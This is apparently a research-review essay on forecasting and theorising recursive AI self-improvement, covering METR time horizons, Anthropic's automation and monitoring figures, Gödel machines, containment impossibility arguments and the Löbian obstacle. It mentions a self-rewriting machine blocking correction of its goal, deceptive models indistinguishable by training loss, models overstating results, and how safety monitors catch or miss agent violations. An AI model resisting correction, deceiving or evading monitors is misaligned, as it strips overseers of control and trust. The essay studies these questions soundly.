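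Errors in the time horizons matter less. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it is sometimes based on a few attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, added this uncertainty to the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. On an exponential trend, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast by only about four months. The doubling time could still be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled. This has not been tested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check it.

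Doubling the length of tasks that AI can complete does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anthropic's models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between March 2024 and early 2025, so some of their apparent progress in that period may come from using task length as the scale. More recent doublings are easier to compare with each other.

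Long time horizons are hard to measure because there are few long tasks to test models on. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 soon afterwards, it estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Adding long tasks takes a lot of specialists' time, since having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours.

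In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. The Opus 4.6 result led her to write in March that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative" (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Yet METR's November figure of up to 27 hours for public models is close to her original prediction. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, but the trend seems to have been a better predictor here than one noisy result.

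### What Anthropic counts

Time horizons describe what AI can do in a test, while Anthropic publishes figures on what AI does in the company's research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). To produce this figure, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, chat messages and documents and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated each kind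 on Epoch AI's scale of automation. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

The increase from 1% to 26% in six months is weak evidence of what comes next, because very different curves fit two points equally well. The projections below assume that the February figure was exactly 1%. An exponential curve reaches 90% in about November 2026 and passes 100%, which is impossible, a week later. A logistic curve, which flattens as it nears 100%, reaches 90% in about February 2027, and a straight line does so in about December 2027. A curve that levels off at 50% also fits both points, and it never reaches 90%.

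The July list of tasks also reflects the work at a single point in time. If people hand those tasks to AI and move on to new ones that AI can't do, an index based on the list will approach 100% while people remain as busy as ever. Anthropic could avoid this by drawing a new list at regular intervals.

The oversight figures are relevant to whether people can still correct AI systems. In August a monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions by AI agents. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review roughly 50 of them. These figures show how much the monitors catch. To learn how much they miss, the company would have to plant known violations and count how many get through.

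Anthropic had published other evidence in June:

- **Code.** In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.
- **Training speed.** In the test that asks Claude to speed up the training of a small AI, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against applying it to real training runs.
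- **Choosing the next step.** Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

The last of these tests put the researchers at a disadvantage, because Anthropic selected moments when their choices had room for improvement. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test is stronger evidence that models are improving than that they make better choices than researchers overall.

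The fourfold productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff. Staff had to guess how much they would have produced without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had objected to an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because of its small sample, the wording of its questions, and because people generally find such gains hard to estimate. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

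### From faster researchers to faster progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and staff interviews to try to measure how much faster AI itself is improving, which none of these figures shows. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

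This is the most direct measurement of the loop so far, but outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The main public evidence is a graph of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the acceleration in such graphs depends on where the analyst assumes the trend changes. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses an earlier Anthropic graph, ending with Mythos Preview, in which progress becomes 1.86 times as fast if the trend changes at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times as fast if it changes one model later. METR's graph has more points, including unreleased models, and they rule out a single jump with no acceleration afterwards. But dprkay (2026), in a forum comment in *dprkay's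 Shortform*, finds that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. If the jump came mostly from moving to a new, larger family of models, AI's research work explains less of the total improvement.

Progress has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that growth in its index nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models and expanded reinforcement learning. At that time, Claude wrote at most a few percent of Anthropic's code. METR needs its redacted evidence to show that the cause is different this time. Epoch AI also found that the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so it may not extend to other work.

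Analysts also disagree about how much AI must speed up researchers to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in steps:

1. Capability depends on software efficiency multiplied by training compute, so their growth rates add up. If software supplied between half and two thirds of the old growth, it must now advance 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.
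2. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If both matter equally and the compute for experiments grows as before, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in software progress. This gives a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary gain might be about 10.

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold, which fits this estimate. But Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the gain needed to double the pace at only about fivefold. Anthropic had earlier put it at about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it then observed. If that was right, a tenfold gain in labour couldn't have doubled the pace by itself, and something else must have contributed.

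Even a confirmed doubling could be a one-off gain from better tools, which would fade if the returns to research effort were below 1.

### Tests of research judgement

According to Anthropic, people are still better than AI at judging which problems matter and which results to trust. If AI stays weak at this, people will remain a bottleneck however fast the rest of the research becomes.

In October 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn published *TasteVal*, which tests this kind of judgement on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a fixed coding agent does the programming, which separates judgement from coding skill. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts. AI models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Such gains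 would ease the compute bottleneck in the growth models.

AI did worse in other tests. In the same month, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. In July, Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on two research questions from unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the studies' authors rejected both results.

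METR's November update included similar tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's researchers judged none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results are compatible. *TasteVal* measures how efficiently a model investigates a question that someone else has chosen. Epoch AI's test required a new idea, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to satisfy experts who knew the subject. Models seem to do best when someone has already defined the problem and the measure of success. Some of the failures may already be out of date, since two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task. But those models had already been exposed to the human method, so their success is weaker evidence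 that they could have invented it.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a further doubt by comparing extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on AI's performance in their own everyday research. One extrapolation implied that in September 2026 the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares the same models, the ratios are still 33 and 41.

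Some of the gap comes from the extrapolation rather than from METR's tests. METR's own figure in November was at most 27 hours at 50% success, and a model's time horizon at 80% is always shorter. Anthropic's models may also be ahead of the others. Naam's finding about growth is harder to dismiss: OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Forecasts would shift by only months if time horizons were too long by a constant factor, but they could be wrong by years if time horizons grow more slowly in real work than in tests.

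### Why the same data support opposite forecasts

CSET's workshop described four ways the automation of AI research could develop. The last column of the table gives an observation that would be evidence for each.

| Model | What happens | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over more and more of the research, and each gain speeds up the next | AI's share and the pace of progress keep rising together |
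| Fizzle | AI takes over the research, but further gains require too much effort | AI's share keeps rising while progress slows |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some activities, and the rest limit the overall pace | The same human tasks remain and take up a growing share of the time |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | People remain essential, but their tasks keep changing |

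All four models are consistent with AI's share rising from under 1% to 26% and progress doubling in speed. Their predictions differ about what happens later, which depends on whether the remaining tasks are like those AI has already taken over. A trend cannot show this, because it includes only tasks that AI has already mastered or attempted. Suppose AI takes over the easy 60% of research in two years. If the other 40% consists of longer tasks of the same kind, AI might take those over in another year or so. If it requires a different ability, AI's share could stop at 60%, but the curve up to that point would look the same in both cases.

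CSET gives an example of how the two camps can fit the same evidence to their views. In 2025, models still struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools and thought models would soon catch up. When AI automates a new task, those who expect fast progress count it as a step towards full automation. Sceptics reply that developers automate the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so the next obstacle is only getting closer.

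Evidence would count for more if each side said in advance what it expected to see. CSET arranges research tasks on a ladder that rises from engineering to running experiments, proposing experiments and setting a research strategy. The time AI takes to get from one rung to the next is some evidence of when it will reach the top. When CSET published its report in January 2026, it knew of no tests for the upper two rungs. *TasteVal* and METR's evaluation-design task have since begun to test the third rung, with opposite results. The top rung is harder to test because a realistic test would need a company's codebase, data and records of past experiments. CSET warns that there may be little evidence of progress on that rung until shortly before full automation.

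CSET also proposes indicators that only the companies can supply. One is the ratio of compute for experiments designed by AI to compute for experiments designed by people, which would show how far managers trust AI's judgement. Others are the share of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author, and the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one. Job advertisements are easier to observe but may change too late, since AI can reduce people's role in research before a company changes whom it hires. CSET especially recommends tracking the pace of progress directly, for example through the compute needed to reach a given training error. Companies could collect this figure now, and it would help distinguish runaway progress from progress that tapers off.

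### Scaling laws

The most successful extrapolations in AI are scaling laws, which predict how well a large model will learn from the results of smaller ones. A common form is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the model's average error when it predicts the next fragment of text, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of training text. Developers fit the other five numbers to a series of small training runs. E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data. The two exponents determine how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as N and D grow. If α is 0.3, for example, making the model ten times larger halves the term that depends on size. Before paying for a full training run, developers can use the formula to decide how large the model should be.

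This formula comes closer than time horizons to what Fermi's team had in Chicago, because developers can check it at small scale and keep checking it as they scale up. But it predicts only L, the model's average error over all kinds of text. A small fall in L could come from slightly better spelling everywhere or from a new ability to find security holes, which affects only a tiny part of the text. The formula also doesn't predict motives. A helpful model and a deceptive one could predict text equally well, and later training changes behaviour in ways that L doesn't measure.

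The "recursive improvement scaling laws" that Genewein and colleagues want would have to predict where a self-improving system plateaus. To fit such a law, researchers would need many complete loops of self-improvement, started from models of different strength and run under the same conditions. Companies produce only a few generations of models a year, and from one generation to the next they change the compute, the data and the staff as well as the AI's contribution. Small experimental loops cost less to run, but they may stop producing improvements early simply because the models are weak. A law fitted to them would predict a plateau that a stronger model could pass.

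## Proofs about programs that rewrite themselves

Growth models and trend lines start from what AI systems have already done. A proof could also cover what a program has not yet done, because a program's code and inputs together determine everything it does. If each generation could prove that its changes to the code preserved some property, such as pursuing a certain goal, people would know that the hundredth generation had that property without testing it.

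Some researchers have designed idealised programs that rewrite themselves only when a proof justifies the change. Others have used theorems about the limits of computation to argue that nobody can predict or contain a superintelligent program. If they are right, the strong reading of the claim holds and no principled method is possible.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on statements that refer to themselves inspired it. The machine has four main parts:

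- a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can start as any ordinary learning algorithm;
- a utility function, which expresses the machine's goal as a number, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life;
- a set of axioms, which describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment;
- a proof searcher, which looks for a possible rewrite together with a proof that the machine should make it.

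The searcher is after a theorem of one particular form:

u(switch to the new code at time t) > u(keep the present code at time t)

Here u is expected utility. Once the searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the new code, which may replace everything, including the searcher. The searcher can prove that the left side of the inequality is larger without calculating either side. For example, the proof may be easy if a rewrite takes a moment to install and doubles the speed of a subroutine that the machine will use for years.

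Keeping the present code leaves the machine free to find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now has higher expected utility than keeping the present code therefore also shows that waiting for a better rewrite is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its utility function and provided that its axioms are consistent. Because the value of switching now depends on all the rewrites that will follow, one proof covers the later generations too. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old one.

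This guarantee comes closer than any growth model to describing what the resulting systems would be like, because every generation would serve the original utility function. But the guarantee is only as good as that function. Schmidhuber notes that if the environment gives the most reward for endlessly repeating one simple action, the machine may delete its proof searcher and most of its other software, which is an optimal rewrite by its own standard. The design also has nothing to help people correct a badly chosen utility function. The machine would block a correction if it could prove that doing so would raise its expected utility.

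Nobody has built a practically useful Gödel machine, partly because the search for proofs takes so long. The initial searcher tries out programs that generate proofs, and it gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. If the programming language has ten instructions and the right program is fifty instructions long, that program gets about one part in 10⁵⁰ of the search time. The machine could speed up its searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that doing so was useful. AI systems now find difficult proofs by much better methods, so this obstacle is smaller than it was in 2003.

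The axioms are a harder problem. The inequality is about expected reward in the real world, so the axioms must describe how the world responds to the machine's actions. Schmidhuber gives examples where this is feasible, such as finding a short route through a network or settling a conjecture about prime numbers. In another example, a robot looks for petrol in an environment that follows a stated probability distribution. Nobody has comparable axioms for an AI company's users, data and competitors. If the axioms are wrong, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

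A Gödel machine also has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove. This would exclude most of the progress in machine learning, where developers adopt a technique because it worked in tests. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that practical self-improving systems have replaced proof with statistical tests, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tries its rewrites on benchmarks.

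### Rice's theorem and the universal safety checker

One impractical design doesn't show that every method must fail. Arguments for that stronger conclusion usually start from the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, in every case, whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose a program H could correctly predict whether any program would stop on any given input. A programmer could then write a contrary program that takes the code of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. The contrary program runs for ever if H predicts that the program it was given would stop, and stops otherwise. Given its own code, the contrary program stops exactly when H predicts that it will not. H is therefore wrong about at least one program, which contradicts the assumption.

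A perfect safety checker would have to solve the same problem. Take any harmless calculation T with an input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. When T finishes, do something that harms people.

Suppose the new program runs a program T on an input I, does harm if T stops, and is safe otherwise. T could, for example, search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. The new program is then safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which says there is no such number, is true, so a checker would have to settle the conjecture to judge whether the program is safe. A checker that judged every program of this form correctly would also determine whether any T stops on any I, which Turing proved impossible.

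Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost any property of a program's behaviour. If some programs have the property and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof uses the same trick. If a program that runs for ever without output lacks the property, some other program Q has it. A program that runs T on I and then behaves like Q has the property exactly when T stops. If the endless program has the property, the same argument works for the property's opposite. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which are easy to check.

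Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this to AI. A journal published their paper in 2021, and it is probably the best-known argument for the strong reading. It runs as follows:

1. They grant the best case, in which someone has written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language.
2. They define containment as stopping a program when it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. This requires a function, Harm(R, D), that decides whether program R will harm people when the state of the world is D.
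3. Using the two-step program above, they prove that no such function works for every R and D.
4. They assume that a superintelligence can simulate any other program, that the world can present it with any input, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms people.
5. They conclude that no computation can contain a superintelligence.

The proof in step 3 is correct, but the conclusion does not follow for every superintelligence. No procedure works for all programs, but somebody may still be able to prove a particular program safe. A program can also be able to simulate any other program and still have no way to carry out the harmful operation, because its designers left that operation out or blocked access to it.

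Their definition of containment is also very demanding, since it requires a checker to allow every safe program and block every harmful one. A more cautious checker would let a program run only if it came with a proof of safety. This checker would block many safe programs, but it would never let a harmful one through as long as its assumptions about the world were true. Rice's theorem does not rule it out, because checking a finished proof is a routine calculation that always ends.

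Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, works for restricted classes of programs and inputs. But they argue that the problems people want superintelligent machines to help with, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, rule out these restrictions. They are right that an open-ended world is a serious obstacle, because whether a program harms people depends on much more than its code. But this is a difficulty in describing the world and defining harm, and they had set the definition of harm aside in step 1. Their other point, that a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language, is weaker, because designers who use such a language can still choose programs that they can prove things about.

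One of the paper's examples shows that people can solve particular cases of a problem even when the theorem rules out a general solution. A "busy beaver" is a tiny program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, and no general procedure can identify all busy beavers. At the time of the paper, about 40 programs with only five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

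Real computers have finite memories, which weakens the argument further in principle. Schmidhuber argues, about his own machine, that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, while a real machine meets only a limited number of events in its lifetime. A checker could in theory go through every state of a finite machine, but even 300 bits of memory have about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In practice, designers still need programs that they can reason about without trying every case.

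Even Yampolskiy, who has published many impossibility arguments about AI, accepts the main reply to the problem with Rice's theorem. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, he grants that programs designed with a specific goal in mind avoid it. He sees a different difficulty in telling whether a new version is better. If one version plays better chess and the other better poker, deciding which is better overall requires some way of weighing the two skills. A utility function would supply the weights, but there is no agreed one for general intelligence. A system would also have to test for intelligence above its own level.

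His paper also offers a short proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem but can rewrite itself into a program that can. Then the original program can solve the problem by first rewriting itself, which contradicts the assumption. By this standard, AlphaZero never improved at chess, because its starting code already contained the learning process that made it superhuman. The argument shows only that the later abilities were latent in the original program, which is irrelevant to how quickly they emerge or how dangerous they are.

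### Predicting a program smarter than its makers

Another impossibility proof does not depend on Turing's work. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

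Step 2 leaves out predictors that use tools. Someone with a copy of the program and its inputs could run the copy and read off its decisions without being clever, but would then have to contain a second superintelligence. More importantly, the proof rules out only the exact prediction of every decision. Yampolskiy accepts that predictions can still be better than chance. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know which moves it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win.

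We can be certain of some predictions about a chess program without understanding its strategy. For example, if a simple routine checks each move against the rules before the program plays it, the program will never make an illegal move, however good it becomes.

The comparison with chess has limits. Deep Blue's developers wrote its objective into the code, but nobody can read a trained AI system's goals from its code. A game of chess also has an agreed result and no side effects. Yampolskiy points out that in the real world there are infinitely many ways to reach any goal, and most of them are undesirable and unsafe. Confidence that a system will achieve its goal therefore doesn't justify confidence that it is safe.

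Yampolskiy's proof rules out approving a successor by going through its future decisions one at a time. It does not establish his conclusion that perfectly safe AI will always be impossible, because a system could be made safe by restrictions that hold whatever it decides, such as a game program's check for illegal moves. Yampolskiy cites a principle named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, that an agent must approve the design of a smarter agent without knowing exactly what that agent will do. The approval therefore has to rest on general facts about the design.

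### The Löbian obstacle

One promising general reason to trust a successor would be that it acts only on what it can prove. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that this is not enough if the successor uses the same logic as its maker. They worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studied the theory of self-improving AI long before large language models existed.

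Imagine an agent that reasons in a theory T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. It takes an action only if T proves that the action is good, where "good" has some precise meaning, such as "achieves the goal and harms nobody". The agent is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory, but finds proofs faster. It cannot list the successor's future actions. It does know that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is good. To conclude that b really is good, it needs one more step:

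If T proves that b is good, then b is good.

This seems harmless, since the agent relies on T for everything it does. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that T can establish a statement of this kind only if T already proves, without any help from it, that b is good. Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's discovery that a consistent theory of this type cannot prove its own consistency. Write φ for "b is good":

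1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
2. Form a new theory, T′, by adding to T the axiom that φ is false. T′ then proves that T does not prove φ, since φ would otherwise be true.
3. If T does not prove φ, then T′ is consistent, because any contradiction in T′ would amount to a proof of φ in T. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside T′, so T′ proves its own consistency.
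4. By Gödel's result, T′ must be inconsistent. The axiom that φ is false therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

To approve the successor without knowing its actions, the agent needs the extra step for every possible b. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is good, including the disastrous ones, so a proof in T would be worthless as a test. Any theory useful for choosing actions must therefore lack the step the agent needs, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

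A stronger theory can supply the missing step. Let T₁ be T with the added assumption that whatever T proves is true. Let T₂ be T₁ with the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. After a hundred generations, the agent reasons in T and can approve no more successors of this kind. The designers could start with a million levels, but they would have to fix the number in advance, and each successor, though meant to be an improvement, would reason in a weaker theory than its maker.

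The Löbian obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, whose optimality theorem applies to every rewrite that the machine can prove useful. The obstacle suggests that the machine cannot prove many interesting rewrites useful. The machine can prove that a faster subroutine gives the same results as the old one. But if the new code would choose actions through its own proofs, its value depends on whether those proofs can be trusted, which the machine's axioms cannot establish in general.

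In an online exchange, *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant proposed requiring a proof of safety for every modification. This would rule out some safe modifications that have no such proof, but the participant thought that loss acceptable. Another replied that MIRI's work starts from this strategy and that the problem is larger than losing a few safe modifications. The obstacle affects the whole class of successors that reason at least as powerfully as their makers and decide for themselves what to do, and these are the successors that matter most in RSI.

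### Partial ways round it

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call an agent "tiling" if it will approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. One of their techniques adds to the theory a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. When a successor proves a statement about κ, its maker may conclude the same statement about κ − 1. Each generation still goes down a level, as in the series of theories above, but all generations can use the same theory because it does not specify where the series ends. However, designers have to express goals in terms of κ, for instance as "nobody comes to harm in the next κ steps". The technique is also designed for agents that act on proofs, and no real system can prove much about the effects of its actions.

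Too much trust also causes problems. Suppose an agent's goal is for a button to be pressed at some point, and the agent fully trusts its successors. It can prove that one of them will press the button, so it doesn't need to press it now. Each successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it. Yampolskiy lists this "procrastination paradox" among the obstacles to self-improvement, since a system could likewise postpone every useful change to its code. A solution must therefore let an agent trust a successor enough to build it, but not enough to leave everything to it.

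*Vingean Reflection*, a MIRI report by Fallenstein and Soares (2015), addresses the general problem of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are more intelligent than it is. One design from this line of research divides the agent into a "suggester", which proposes an action along with a proof that the action is acceptable, and a small "verifier", which carries out the action only if the proof is valid. The suggester can be as clever and opaque as its designers like. A successor could have a far better suggester and keep the old verifier, so nobody would have to predict what it would propose. This greatly reduces the amount of code people have to trust, but it does not remove the Löbian obstacle, because the agent must still believe that whatever the verifier accepts is good.

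Another approach is for the agent to reason with probabilities instead of proofs. The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which is about proof, does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. But standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it cannot describe an agent that expects its successor to work out things that it has not.

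Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced logical induction in 2016 to try to fill this gap. The method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted, and revises them as it computes. For instance, before it had time to calculate a distant digit of π, it would learn to give each possible value a probability of about 10%.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains logical induction through betting. The classic argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept some set of bets that is certain to lose money. Logical induction requires only that no simple and efficiently computable betting strategy can keep exploiting the reasoner. A reasoner that meets this standard has many of the properties that self-trust requires. In the long run, for example, if it learned that its later self would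 give a statement a probability of 90%, it would give the statement roughly 90% too.

The guarantees of logical induction hold only in the long run, which is a serious limitation. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. Logical induction is also a theory of belief, so it does not by itself specify how an agent should act. And probabilistic trust can decline over many generations. If each generation had an independent 99% chance of preserving the original goal, the chance that the goal survived a hundred generations would be only 37%. Proofs are appealing partly because they would prevent small errors from accumulating in this way.

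Demski and colleagues tried to prove that agents which maximise expected utility can tile. They define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in.

In one version of the theory, the agent plans at the outset how to respond to every observation it could ever make. This agent provably has no reason to modify itself, because the model assumes that only behaviour affects the outcome, and the agent could plan any behaviour that self-modification would produce without modifying itself. This hardly answers Vinge's problem, since the agent has decided everything in advance and has no smarter future self to trust.

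The other version chooses one response at a time. The agent does not know what it will choose in other situations, only that it will use the same procedure. Demski and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions it, too, never strictly prefers to modify itself. This respects Vinge's principle much better, but the assumptions are strong:

- A self-modification can change only one of the agent's responses, and it cannot trigger further modifications.
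- The agent must estimate the value of its best later choice as well as if it already knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.
- The agent expects its separate choices to fit together, so that the best response in one situation does not depend on coordination with another.

This theorem also doesn't match the conditions of RSI. It shows that an ideal agent has no reason to change, but developers build successors because present systems have faults. The agent in the model gains nothing from thinking faster, because it already computes its best action without using any time or computing power. Speed and efficiency are among the main gains that AI companies look for.

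*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a later paper that builds on this result, relaxes the assumption that the agent knows the value of its future choices. If the agent underestimates that value by at most ε, its preference for modifying itself is also at most ε. When an agent learns from experience, its average error shrinks towards zero over time, but it can still make bad mistakes early on, and a mistaken rewrite might be impossible to undo. Demski and colleagues expect that realistic theorems will always need some limits on self-modification, because a learning agent cannot see all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in a finite time.

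### From ideal agents to trained networks

These models differ greatly from real machines, even setting neural networks aside. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace much of this gap to treating an agent as separate from its surroundings. In most theories of rational choice, the agent acts on the world from outside and can model it in every detail. A real AI system runs on a computer that is part of the world, so its model of the world must be smaller than the world. It must also reason about itself as an object in that world. Logical induction and the work on tiling address parts of this problem, but nobody has combined the parts into a complete theory. Demski and colleagues present their theorems as sketches that are far from giving significant practical advice.

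A more basic difficulty is that trained networks do not select their actions by proof. A language model produces each piece of text by multiplying and adding billions of numbers that training has adjusted. It has no theory T and no explicit utility function, and it can act without first proving anything. The Löbian obstacle therefore cannot stop it from writing the training code for a successor, and the guarantees of the Gödel machine and the tiling agents do not apply to it.

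Adding a proof checker to a language model would not be enough to guarantee that its successor behaves well. In the idealised work, an agent proves theorems about code whose operation the axioms describe. An AI company usually makes a successor by training a network on huge amounts of data, so a useful proof would have to show how the trained network will behave. Someone would also have to define "good" behaviour precisely enough for a theorem. A language model can help prove that ordinary software meets its specification, but that is a much smaller task than proving that the next language model will have acceptable goals.

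The problem the theorists identified does carry over to companies that develop AI. A company that approves a model more capable than its staff cannot check each of the model's future decisions, and if it asks an earlier model for an opinion, it needs a reason to trust that opinion. The earlier model may share the successor's blind spots, especially if both learned from similar data. This resembles the Löbian obstacle, where an agent tries to vouch for a successor that relies on the same assumptions, but Löb's theorem does not show that people or networks must fail at the task. People often have good reasons to trust experts whose work they cannot follow, such as a long record of correct predictions.

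The July 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues tries to connect the older theory with language models. It starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's argument, made in the late 1940s, that machines can build others at least as complex as themselves only if they are above a critical level of complexity, and that machines below that level can only build simpler ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recursive self-improvement in language models has a similar threshold, which depends on introspection, a system's ability to simulate its own operation and the changes it might make.

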